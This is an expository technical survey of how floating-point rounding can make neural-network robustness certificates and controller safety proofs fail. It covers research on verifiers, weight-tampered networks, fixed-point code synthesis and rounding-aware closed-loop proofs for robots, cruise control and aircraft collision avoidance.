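*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier never certifies a false property of the network's real-arithmetic model, while a practically sound verifier never certifies a false property of the deployed network.

Verifiers also run on finite-precision computers, so even theoretical soundness requires accounting for rounding error. The usual solution is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, as in Cyranka and colleagues' proofs about bad pendulum runs. The verifier's range then contains the exact result, but it may not contain the deployed network's result.

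Three numbers are enough to show this. In double precision, the numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to $2^{53}$ gets $2^{53}$ back. Working from left to right, it therefore finds

$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad 2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1 = 1.$$

Suppose a verifier adds in the second order. No step needs rounding, so the verifier computes a range containing only 1 and certifies that the sum is at least 1. That is true in exact arithmetic, but a deployed program that adds in the first order outputs 0. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would also give 1. A verifier that used the first order would round $2^{53} + 1$ both down and up and get a range of 0 to 2, which includes both outputs.

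With everyday numbers, adding in a different order usually changes the last digit at most. In double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ is 0.6000000000000001 and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ is 0.6. The result also depends on the number format. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

### Why the order varies from run to run

A neuron with 1,000 inputs has to add 1,000 products. A single-threaded program adds them one after another, always in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) divides them among many threads and then combines the threads' partial sums. If it combines them as they arrive, the order depends on which thread finishes first. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *TAO* that, for such reasons, even repeated runs of one network on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs. Manufacturers' software libraries also rearrange sums and merge operations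 for speed, in ways that can depend on the processor and on how many inputs it handles at once.

### The first systematic search for wrong certificates

Users had occasionally noticed wrong results from verifiers, but Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to look for them systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), then used the verifier MIPVerify to try to prove that small changes to an image could not alter its classification. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for the digits and 2/255 for the photographs.

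The search begins by darkening an ordinary image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Ideally, lowering the brightness by one more part in ten million would make certification fail. MIPVerify then finds the permitted variant of this image with the smallest margin, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. If this works, the margin is small enough for rounding errors to outweigh it. The search then changes pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, keeps the changes that lower the computed margin, and stops when the network misclassifies the image. The misclassified image is still inside the region that MIPVerify certified.

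Jia and Rinard did this for 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, which made 320 cases. They found a wrong certificate in 82 of them:

| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
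| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In 18 of the cases, the network misclassified the smallest-margin image without any random changes.

The search pushes every image to the edge of what MIPVerify will certify, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary use. The number could also have been higher, since some attempts failed only because the solver ran out of time.

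CROWN, the incomplete verifier, did better on the digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds kept it from issuing wrong certificates. Jia and Rinard got wrong certificates from CROWN only by designing the network themselves, and those certificates failed on all five implementations.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, such as proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Nothing guarantees that the error stays within that margin, and whoever chooses the weights can make it much larger.

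### Proofs about the deployed network

Szász and colleagues restated the problem so that it concerns the network that runs. Let $f(x)$ be the margin of the real-arithmetic model at input $x$, and let $D$ be the region of interest. The usual verification problem is to prove that

$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Now let $\mathcal{E}$ be the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the possible orders of operation. Let $X$ be the set of inputs that the environment can represent. For each of these inputs, let $r(x; \mathcal{E})$ be the set of all outputs that might occur, since there may be more than one. The deployed problem is to prove that

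$$z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D \cap X \text{ and every } z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}).$$

There are fewer inputs to cover than before, but each may have several outputs.

Szász and colleagues then proved that, for plain sums, interval analysis is practically sound if the environment always adds in one known order and the analysis uses the same order and number format. If any order may occur, it is enough to analyse the one with the lowest machine result, because rounding down at each step can't give a higher result. Analysing an arbitrary order can fail: for any standard floating-point format and rounding mode, some input and some order of analysis give a range that misses a possible output.

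There is also no easy way to find the order of addition that gives the lowest result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and neither does sorting them by absolute value. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, but they haven't proved it.

Researchers have shown that someone who controls the weights can make a network behave normally in most deployment environments and quite differently in one. One of their digit classifiers correctly identified 98.11% of test images when a program on an ordinary processor handled them one at a time, but only 0.11% when the same program handled them ten at a time. Other classifiers switched between the same two accuracies when the precision changed between 32 and 64 bits.

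Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images each. All ten configurations missed the behaviour that depended on precision. The researchers also tested three networks, of increasing difficulty, whose behaviour depended on the order of addition. Every configuration detected this behaviour in the easiest network, six missed it in the middle one, and all ten missed it in the hardest. The last result is weaker evidence against the verifiers, because the hardest network's bad behaviour is possible in principle but did not occur in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They count it anyway, arguing that nobody can reliably list every order that a complex system might use.

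### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

A verifier needn't find the worst order if it can bound the error for all orders at once. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, relies on a classical result of this kind. If a computer adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in any order, and each operation has a relative error of at most $u$, the total error is at most

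$$\left((1+u)^n - 1\right)\sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

which is roughly $nu$ times the sum of the absolute values (plus a minute allowance for numbers close to zero). In the three-number example, $u = 2^{-53}$ and the absolute values add up to about $2^{54}$, so the error is at most about 6. The machine's answer must therefore lie between about −5 and 7. That is crude, but it covers both 0 and 1.

Murray applies this to a fast type of certificate based on a Lipschitz constant. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin $m$, then a margin greater than $L\varepsilon$ at $x$ rules out a change of class within distance $\varepsilon$. The deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore goes from the machine's margin to the exact one and back. Let $\hat m$ be the machine's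 margin, $E_0$ a bound on its error at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ a bound on its error anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. For every input $x'$ in that range,

$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_0 - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon.$$

If the last expression is positive, the deployed network assigns the same class to every representable input in the range.

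Murray calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by a known factor, and it adds new rounding error. The certifier also checks at every layer that no number can exceed the largest value in the format, since the error formula fails if one does. A second version runs the same network in double precision at $x$ and uses the measured difference to tighten the bounds.

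The cost is that fewer inputs pass. These are the percentages of test inputs that each version certified for networks running in single precision:

| Task | Real arithmetic only | With worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
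| EMNIST, 62 character classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 character classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the bound on the rounding error grows with the size of the input. The photographs have far more pixels than the character images, so their inputs are large compared with the distance $\varepsilon$. The network's size isn't the cause, since a network with the same design loses little more than one percentage point on 62 character classes. Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

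Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The formal proof covers only left-to-right addition, although the classical bound holds for every order. The certifier is ordinary Python code that has not been formally verified, and its guarantee doesn't extend to GPU routines that depart from standard floating-point rules. The six networks were all dense classifiers that Murray or earlier researchers had trained to be robust.

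An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding during execution, although Szász and colleagues showed that its guarantee doesn't extend to every order or format. On five image networks, Murray found that ERAN's single-precision GPU analysis certified almost nothing for four of them. Even a lenient variant that undercounts the rounding kept only between 1.3% and 70% of its real-arithmetic result on four networks. Murray's certifier kept at least 98.3% on four and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. (The comparison is not quite like for like, since the two tools certify regions of different shapes.)

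### Verifying the program code

Another approach is to verify the program instead of an idealised network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) wrote neural networks and their components as C programs, which specify the number format and the order of operations. A proof about such a program assumes little beyond the correctness of the compiler, the mathematical library and the processor.

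One example is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output. It is $x/(1 + |x|)$, which always increases with $x$ in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 for 15 but 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286. The divisor should be 16.00000286, but single precision can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it up to about 16.00000381 and the quotient is too small.

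Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 programs, after first establishing the correct verdicts as far as they could. For functions of one variable, they tested all of the roughly four billion single-precision inputs. Testing every input is already impractical for functions of two variables, which have about 18 quintillion input combinations. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases on average, wrong in 3% and inconclusive in the rest.

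CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones, all of which reported a fault in a safe program. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of certifying ten unsafe programs as safe. ESBMC solved 162 programs and made no errors. All the researchers are involved in developing ESBMC, though they left it unchanged for the tests. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs with networks trained for control tasks, such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft, and the other seven tools solved none.

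Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools aren't ready for this task, and progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs and got ten others wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

### Checking a run instead of a region

Yao and colleagues address the related problem of checking that a remote computer ran the agreed network on the agreed input. Their system, TAO, accepts an output if the result of each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication, is within an allowed error, because requiring identical digits would reject honestly computed results from different GPUs.

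The computer's operator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, and others then have a limited time to repeat the calculation and object. If someone objects, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation into smaller parts until they find a single operation on which they disagree. TAO then checks that operation against a worst-case rounding bound, or a committee checks it against error thresholds measured in advance on several types of GPU.

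For some networks, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. None of the attacks that Yao and colleagues designed succeeded against the measured thresholds, but up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B when only the worst-case bounds applied. However, measured thresholds are not proofs, and the committee needs an honest majority. Running TAO on Qwen3-8B added about 0.3% to the response time, excluding the work of anyone who repeats the calculation.

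TAO can therefore show that an output came from the right network, but not that the network is safe for nearby inputs. Because it allows time for objections, it is also better suited to auditing a controller afterwards than to stopping a bad command within a tenth of a second.

### Networks designed for proof

Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network to remove the discrepancy. If all the values a layer receives are multiples of one fixed step and all its weights are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the computer's error is always less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the deployed network then agree completely. However, this design makes the network much coarser, and in 2020 researchers knew far less about training such networks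 to be robust.

The best provably robust networks classify less than 63% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with over 99% for networks without such proofs. Floating-point arithmetic does not, in principle, prevent provably robust networks from closing this gap. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that for any target function, some floating-point network exactly reproduces its rounded values on inputs between −1 and 1. Interval analysis of that network also gives its exact minimum and maximum output over every box of those inputs. So if an ideal robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and has a simple proof of robustness.

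The theorem holds even for networks without the usual nonlinear step in each neuron. In real arithmetic, such a network can compute only a linear function plus a constant, but rounding makes floating-point addition and multiplication slightly nonlinear, and Hwang and colleagues show that this nonlinearity is enough. Their proof assumes a fixed order of addition. It shows that a suitable network exists, but gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find it, and it can't be used to certify an existing network.

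### Ordinary networks with wide margins

The best evidence on networks that nobody has tampered with comes from Murray's tests of an existing certifier. The certifier had been formally proved correct and used exact arithmetic, so any wrong certificate had to come from rounding in the deployed network. Murray easily found 30 wrong certificates for each of three image networks. But they were all for regions with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the radii of 0.141 to 0.3 that people normally use for these networks.

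Murray then searched at those normal radii, using unaltered test images and allowing only changes that an ordinary image file can store. The search wasn't exhaustive, but this time it found no wrong certificates. This result is expected from the arithmetic. A certificate can be wrong only if the rounding errors at two inputs together exceed the spare margin at the certified input plus any overestimate by the certifier. In a normally trained single-precision network, the rounding errors are tiny and most inputs have plenty of margin.

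The benchmark by Manino and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reran in C the inputs that real-arithmetic verifiers had found to violate 208 properties. For 206 of those properties, at least one input still caused a violation. This is only indirect evidence about wrong certificates, because it tests whether known faults survive rounding, not whether rounding creates new ones.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray altered the digit network so that its rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal radius, and at least 24 of those certificates were wrong. For similarly altered clothing and photograph networks, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. The altered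 and unaltered networks are almost the same in real arithmetic, so a verifier that uses it can barely distinguish them. Murray's own certifier rejected every false certificate and certified nothing at the normal radii for the altered networks.

The risk depends a lot on where the weights came from. Single-precision rounding is unlikely to cause trouble for an engineer who trained the network and has wide margins, and the engineer can confirm this by comparing the verifier's lower bound with a bound on that network's rounding error. In the two-neuron example, the lower bound was 0.6, while single-precision rounding would change $y$ by less than a millionth. Someone who accepts a supplier's network because it passed a verifier has much less assurance, since the supplier could have chosen weights that make the rounding errors large.

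With shorter number formats, wrong certificates occur at radii closer to the normal ones, even without an attacker. In half precision, which has 11 significant bits instead of single precision's 24, Murray found wrong certificates at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. These radii are thousands of times larger than in single precision, though still well below the normal ones. Neither Murray's certifier nor the version of ERAN used for comparison could certify any input in half precision. Some chips now use 16-bit or even 8-bit floating point to run networks faster.

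## Can a safety proof include the rounding errors?

Murray's certificates cover one pass through a network. A controller makes a pass in every sampling period, and each rounding error slightly changes the state from which the next pass starts. A safety proof for the closed loop must therefore show that these errors can never add up to cause an accident. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) developed a method for proving this for neural-network controllers in fixed-point arithmetic. When they tried it on a cruise controller that already had a safety proof, they found that the proof relied on the car carrying out its hardest braking command exactly.

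### A rule with no room for error

Their main example is a robot at distance $p$ from a wall. It moves towards the wall at speed $v$, and the controller can change $v$ at least once every $T$ seconds. Suppose that the robot can't reverse. It covers at most $Tv$ in one period, so a sensible rule is to choose any speed with

$$v \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p - Tv \ge 0.$$

A rule like this is a control envelope. It defines which actions are safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open. *CESAR* (2023), which describes a way to compute envelopes automatically, gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only while enough track remains. Engineers need to prove an envelope safe only once, and can then check any controller against it, including a neural network.

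In exact arithmetic, the proof for the robot is short. The distance $t$ seconds into a period is $p - tv$, which lies between $p$ and $p - Tv$, and neither is negative. The next period therefore starts from a safe distance, so the same argument applies to every period and $p \ge 0$ is a safety invariant. Teuber and colleagues confirmed this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with the steps of a program.

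Now suppose that the robot is touching the wall, so $p = 0$. The only permitted speed is 0, and any upward error causes a collision. Braking earlier would only delay the collision. If the robot aims to stop 1 metre from the wall, an error of 0.001 metres per second keeps it moving past that point, and it can't reverse to compensate, so it reaches the wall 1,000 seconds later.

A proof that assumes only a limit on the size of each rounding error has to cover the worst possible sequence of errors, even though rounding errors don't always have the same sign and a computer can store zero exactly. The Patriot's clock error, for example, kept the same sign for 100 hours.

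### Letting the robot reverse

The solution is to change what the robot can do. Let $v$ be negative when the robot backs away, down to $-V_{\max}$, and let $\delta$ be the largest possible error in its speed. The controller now chooses $v$ so that

$$p - T(v + \delta) \ge 0.$$

At the wall, this means backing away at a speed of at least $\delta$, so that the error can't push the robot forward. The actual speed must also stay within the robot's limits, which requires $v - \delta \ge -V_{\max}$. Both conditions can hold at $p = 0$ only if $\delta \le V_{\max}/2$, and Teuber and colleagues proved the new envelope robust up to this limit.

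A second wall at distance $W$ from the first makes reversing risky too. Errors can spread the robot's next position over a range of $2\delta T$. This range has to fit between the walls, so the proof also needs $\delta T \le W/2$.

### A game against bounded errors

To generalise this, Teuber and colleagues treat control as a game. In each period, an opponent first picks a measured distance $\tilde p$ within $\delta_p$ of the true distance $p$. The controller sees only $\tilde p$ and chooses a speed $v$. The opponent then picks the actual speed $\tilde v$ within $\delta_v$ of $v$, and the robot moves. The allowance $\delta_v$ can cover rounding errors, errors in the motor, or both. (In the logic that they use, the player who tries to keep the system safe is called Demon and the opponent is called Angel, which explains the title.)

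An envelope is robust if the controller can keep the system safe forever using only permitted actions, whatever the opponent does. No algorithm can settle every question about such endless games, but the first theorem reduces this one to a check of a single period. Let $I(p)$ mean that $p$ is in the invariant from the original proof, and let $C(p, v)$ mean that the envelope permits speed $v$ at distance $p$. The envelope is robust if, for every $p$ and $\tilde p$ with $I(p)$ and $|\tilde p - p| \le \delta_p$, there is a speed $v$ such that

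$$C(\tilde p, v) \quad\text{and}\quad C(p, \tilde v)\ \text{ for every } \tilde v \text{ with } |\tilde v - v| \le \delta_v.$$

The controller can always find a speed that is permissible at the measured distance and remains permissible at the true distance after any allowed error. The original proof showed that permitted actions preserve the invariant, so the next period starts inside it and the same argument applies again.

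If both error limits are zero, the condition requires only that the envelope permit at least one action in every state of the invariant. This is still worth checking. An envelope that forbids every action would pass an ordinary safety proof, because it permits nothing harmful, but no controller could follow it.

A robust envelope guarantees only that a good choice exists. The second theorem is about the choices that a particular controller $f$ makes. The closed loop is safe if, for all $p$, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde v$,

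$$I(p),\quad |\tilde p - p| \le \delta_p \quad\text{and}\quad |\tilde v - f(\tilde p)| \le \delta_v \quad\text{together imply}\quad C(p, \tilde v).$$

Here $f$ is the network's real-arithmetic model, and $\delta_v$ accounts for the difference between this model and the deployed network. Verifiers that work with real numbers can therefore check the condition without representing individual bits. Verifying the fixed-point network directly would be harder. Teuber and colleagues point out that this problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known, and that existing tools for it can't handle the polynomial conditions that describe the physical process.

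Checking the envelope first also makes failures easier to interpret. Without that check, if a controller fails the second test, the fault could lie in the controller or the envelope. For the robot that can't reverse, every controller fails, so retraining the network wouldn't help.

The first theorem can reject a robust envelope, because its condition may fail only in states the system never reaches. This can't happen if the system is allowed to start from every state in the invariant, as in many published proofs. The method also needs an envelope that already has a safety proof. *CESAR* automates part of the work of producing one, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to draft strategies for hybrid games, to be translated later into formal constraints.

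### The robot in numbers

For the robot, Teuber and colleagues use a formula instead of a neural network:

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}.$$

Let $T = 1$ and $V_{\max} = 10$. With $M = 10$, the formula simplifies to $v = 10p/(p+10)$. This is never more than $p$, so the controller is safe in exact arithmetic. But it gives $v = 0$ at the wall, where any upward error causes a collision.

With $M = 9.5$, every speed is lower by 0.5. If distances are in metres, the robot now comes to rest about 0.53 metres from the wall and backs away when it gets closer. Suppose the sensor and the speed can each be wrong by up to 0.25. In the worst case at the wall, the sensor reads 0.25 and the formula gives $9.5 - 100/10.25$, or about −0.256. The speed error raises this to about −0.006, so the robot still moves away, but barely. KeYmaera X proved the condition for all distances from 0 to 100, with one wall and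 with two.

Any program whose output is always within 0.25 of the formula's therefore has the same guarantee, and the engineer can look for the one that uses the fewest bits. Teuber and colleagues used Daisy, a tool that calculates worst-case rounding errors for fixed-point programs. Daisy starts with a few bits for every variable and adds more until the error is within the limit. It then tries to remove bits from some variables.

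With 32 bits throughout, the worst-case rounding error was 0.00000537, about 47,000 times smaller than the allowance of 0.25, and the calculation took 68 clock cycles. A version with at most 17 bits per variable took 30 cycles. But if rounding uses the whole allowance, none is left for errors in the motor, so the engineer has to divide the allowance between rounding and motor errors.

### How a fixed-point network gets its bit widths

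A neural network has many more variables than the robot's formula, and rounding in one layer affects all the later ones. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji, 2022) turns the choice of bit widths into linear constraints on whole numbers, which a standard solver can handle.

In a small example, the network has three layers of two neurons, and each output may differ from the floating-point network's by at most 0.02. The largest power of two below 0.02 is $2^{-6}$, so each output needs at least 6 fractional bits. Another constraint prevents overflow by limiting each number to 31 bits plus a sign, and others prevent a result from having more fractional bits than its inputs.

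The resulting program uses only whole numbers. For example, to multiply 3.5 by 2, it stores 3.5 as 112 with 5 fractional bits ($112/2^5 = 3.5$) and 2 as 16,777,216 with 23 fractional bits. Their product has 28 fractional bits. Shifting it right by 19 bits leaves 3,584 with 9 fractional bits, which represents 7. For the test input, the two final outputs are 74.8242 instead of 74.8136 and −22.0078 instead of −22.0094, both within the limit.

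This guarantee covers one pass through the network, and an engineer still has to show that an error of 0.02 is harmless in the closed loop. The same is true of Aster, the tool from Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues' *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (2023). Teuber and colleagues considered Aster for their own work but rejected it because it can't use more than 32 bits and its estimates of how large each number can get are too loose for deeper networks.

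### Cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the full method to four neural networks. Two control a car's acceleration relative to the car in front. One of these can output any value in a range, and the other selects braking, keeping the current speed or accelerating. The other two networks belong to VCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and are used when the current advisory is "do not climb" or "do not descend".

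| Network | Neurons | Tolerance | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Bits if uniform | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any value | 256 | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 579 |
| VCAS, "do not climb" | 270 | $25^{-3}$ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 42 | 655 |
| VCAS, "do not descend" | 270 | $25^{-3}$ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 656 |

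The tolerance for VCAS appears as $25^{-3}$ in both the paper's text and its table. Taken literally, that is 0.000064, but it's an odd way to write a tolerance and may be a typo for $25 \times 10^{-3}$, or 0.025.

Earlier researchers had proved the first cruise controller's envelope safe in exact arithmetic. The envelope allowed any acceleration between $-B$ (full braking) and $A$, as long as full braking could still prevent a crash afterwards. Teuber and colleagues found that it was not robust. For example, suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop. If the brakes deliver only 4.9, it needs 10.2 metres, and a car that started braking at the last permitted moment hits the one in front at about 1.4 metres per second.

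Unlike the robot that can't reverse, the car does benefit from braking earlier, because it can keep braking until the gap starts to grow. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to allow for imprecise braking, then proved the new version both safe and robust. The network passed the stricter test without changes.

The network needed 31 or 32 bits per variable even with a rounding tolerance of 1.0, whereas the robot's formula needed only 17 with a quarter of that tolerance. This is probably because Daisy's worst-case bound has to allow for errors in calculations with more than 12,000 parameters. Using different widths for different variables therefore reduced the total number of bits by only 2% to 6% in the four networks and left the number of clock cycles almost unchanged.

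Like VCAS, the cruise controller with three actions picks the action with the highest score, so near a tie, rounding can make the deployed network choose differently from its real-arithmetic model. No proof can rule this out, so the controller's safety proof instead shows that every action the network could choose with errors within the tolerance is safe.

In VCAS, a dangerous encounter means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The guarantee covers only two of the system's networks. Earlier work had shown that the full set is unsafe even in exact arithmetic, so rounding was not the main obstacle to a safe system.

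Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead, which is fair for three of the four networks, but verifying the fourth took more than four times as long. Generating the fixed-point code took between one and a half and two hours for each network. All four networks are small, because the proof has to cover every state in the invariant instead of a small region around one input.

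### Searching for a linear controller that is safe with rounding

For simpler controllers, a program can account for rounding while it searches for the controller. Abate and colleagues do this for processes with linear equations. Their controller computes the command $u = -Kx$, where $x$ is the measured state and $K$ is a table of constants, and the program looks for constants that work in the chosen number format.

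A solver first proposes a $K$ that makes the loop stable in exact arithmetic and keeps one starting state safe for $k$ steps. The program then checks the controller's arithmetic bit for bit from every corner of the box of allowed starting states. If one corner leads to an unsafe state, the solver has to find a new $K$ that keeps the state safe from this corner too. The program then uses interval arithmetic to bound the errors it makes in its own model of the process. Finally, it checks that $k$ is large enough for the slowest oscillation to make a full turn, after which the state should be closer to the target than at the start.

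Abate and colleagues report results for 19 processes, including a helicopter, a satellite and a magnetic suspension system. With half-precision floating point, the program found a controller for each, in a median of 17.8 seconds. With fixed point, using 8 integer bits and 8 fractional bits, it succeeded for 17, in a median of 15.7 seconds, and exceeded the five-hour limit for the other two. The list contains only processes that at least one of the versions could solve, so these numbers are not success rates.

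Rounding stops the state from settling exactly at the target. If each pass starts from a measurement error $\delta$, Abate and colleagues calculate that the state ends up at

$$(I - A_d + B_d K)^{-1} B_d K \delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_d$ and $B_d$ come from the sampled equations. For a loop that halves the deviation and adds an error of 0.01 on each pass, this gives $0.01/(1 - 0.5) = 0.02$, the same limit as for the smallest safety invariant of that loop.

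However, the formula assumes the same error on every pass, so it can underestimate the effect of rounding. If the loop multiplies the deviation by −0.5 instead, the formula gives $0.01/1.5$, or about 0.0067, but errors that alternate in sign can keep the deviation at 0.02.

Checking only the corners has a similar weakness. In exact arithmetic, every starting state is a weighted average of the corners, and its path is the same weighted average of their paths. Rounding breaks this relationship. If a controller rounds to whole numbers, 0 and 1 stay the same, but their average, 0.5, becomes either 0 or 1. The proof that the corners are enough applies to exact linear dynamics, so a rigorous guarantee for every starting state would need an extra margin for rounding. The method of Teuber and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every state in the invariant and every sequence of errors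 up to the limit.

### Proofs with a time limit

Most tools for neural controllers calculate which states a process can reach within a fixed time. Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar (2024), in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, add rounding to this kind of analysis. Their framework, Nexus, first checks that the closed loop stays safe when the controller's output contains an error up to a given limit. It then generates a fixed-point network whose rounding error stays within that limit. Teuber and colleagues divide the problem in the same way, but Nexus addresses a narrower question, such as whether the system is safe for the first 4 seconds.

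A proof that covers a limited time is enough for a manoeuvre with a definite end, such as docking a spacecraft. A cruise controller may run for hours, so a 4-second proof covers the rest of the drive only if the engineer can also show that the car ends those 4 seconds in one of the proof's starting states.

### Choosing the tolerance before the network

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) starts with an error tolerance, whereas Teuber and colleagues start with a trained network and ask how much error it can tolerate. Model predictive control plans a series of commands at each sampling instant but carries out only the first. Planning requires solving an optimisation problem, which can take too long on a small computer, so a neural network learns to imitate the result.

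Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest allowed difference between the network's command and the planner's. If the state after one period changes by at most $L_u$ times a change in the command and at most $L_x$ times a change in the previous state, then after $n$ periods the real state can differ from the planned one by at most

$$\frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\, L_u \varepsilon.$$

The planner keeps its planned states at least this far inside the safe set, and its commands at least $\varepsilon$ inside their limits. Under some further conditions on the end of each plan, Alsmeier and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a plan at the start, it can always find another, and that the state stays near its target even with errors of up to $\varepsilon$.

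The margin can get very large when the planner plans many periods ahead. With $L_x = 1.1$ and $L_u\varepsilon = 0.005$, the margin is about 0.08 after 10 periods but 5.8 after 50, which might exceed the size of the safe set. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the growing margin can leave the planner without a feasible plan in extreme cases.

To guarantee the tolerance, they rely on limits to how quickly the planner's and the network's commands can change with the state, and on training examples that cover the states densely enough. If both commands change by at most 5 units for each unit of change in the state, and every state is within 0.01 of an example, the difference between the two commands is at most 0.1 larger than at the nearest example. Their simulated test, a chemical reactor, has four state variables. Covering a four-dimensional box with sides of length 1 this densely takes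 about six million examples, even if distance is measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate.

This framework can count rounding error as part of the network's deviation from the planner. If the exact network is always within 0.04 of the planner and rounding adds at most 0.01, the deployed network satisfies a tolerance of 0.05. The guarantee then needs a bound on that network's rounding error, such as one from Daisy.

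### When a fixed-point number overflows

All of these error bounds assume that no number exceeds the largest value its format can represent. In signed 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, 127 + 1 gives −128, an error larger than any reasonable tolerance. In *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) try to prevent such overflows during training.

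One method calculates the average square of the numbers in each layer and scales the layer down whenever this average is higher than in the previous layer or above a fixed limit. The average is similar to a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a physical process is stable, but it measures the numbers inside the network rather than the state of the process.

Without the scaling, a small image classifier trained with wrapping arithmetic did little better than chance at precisions from 6 to 16 bits, and more than 11% of the values in its layers overflowed. With the scaling, fewer than 0.012% overflowed, and the classifier reached 86.55% accuracy on handwritten digits at 12 bits. That is still poor for this task, on which Murray's unaltered network reached 98.40%.

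The method reduces overflow but doesn't rule it out. If 1,000 numbers have an average square of 1, one of them could still be as large as 31.6. The scaling also comes after the numbers have wrapped, so it shrinks a value with the wrong sign but doesn't correct the sign. Hamadouche and Hussain tested a classifier, not a controller, so their method is relevant to closed-loop safety only as a way to train networks whose numbers stay in range. A safety proof would still need a guarantee against overflow, such as the one Benmaghnia and colleagues' constraints provide.

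### What the proofs still assume

Even a proof that includes every rounding error applies only to a model of the process. The robot in the example changes speed instantly, but a real one would keep rolling for a moment after a command to reverse. The margin at the wall is only 0.006 metres per second, so this delay could cause a collision, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't prevent it.

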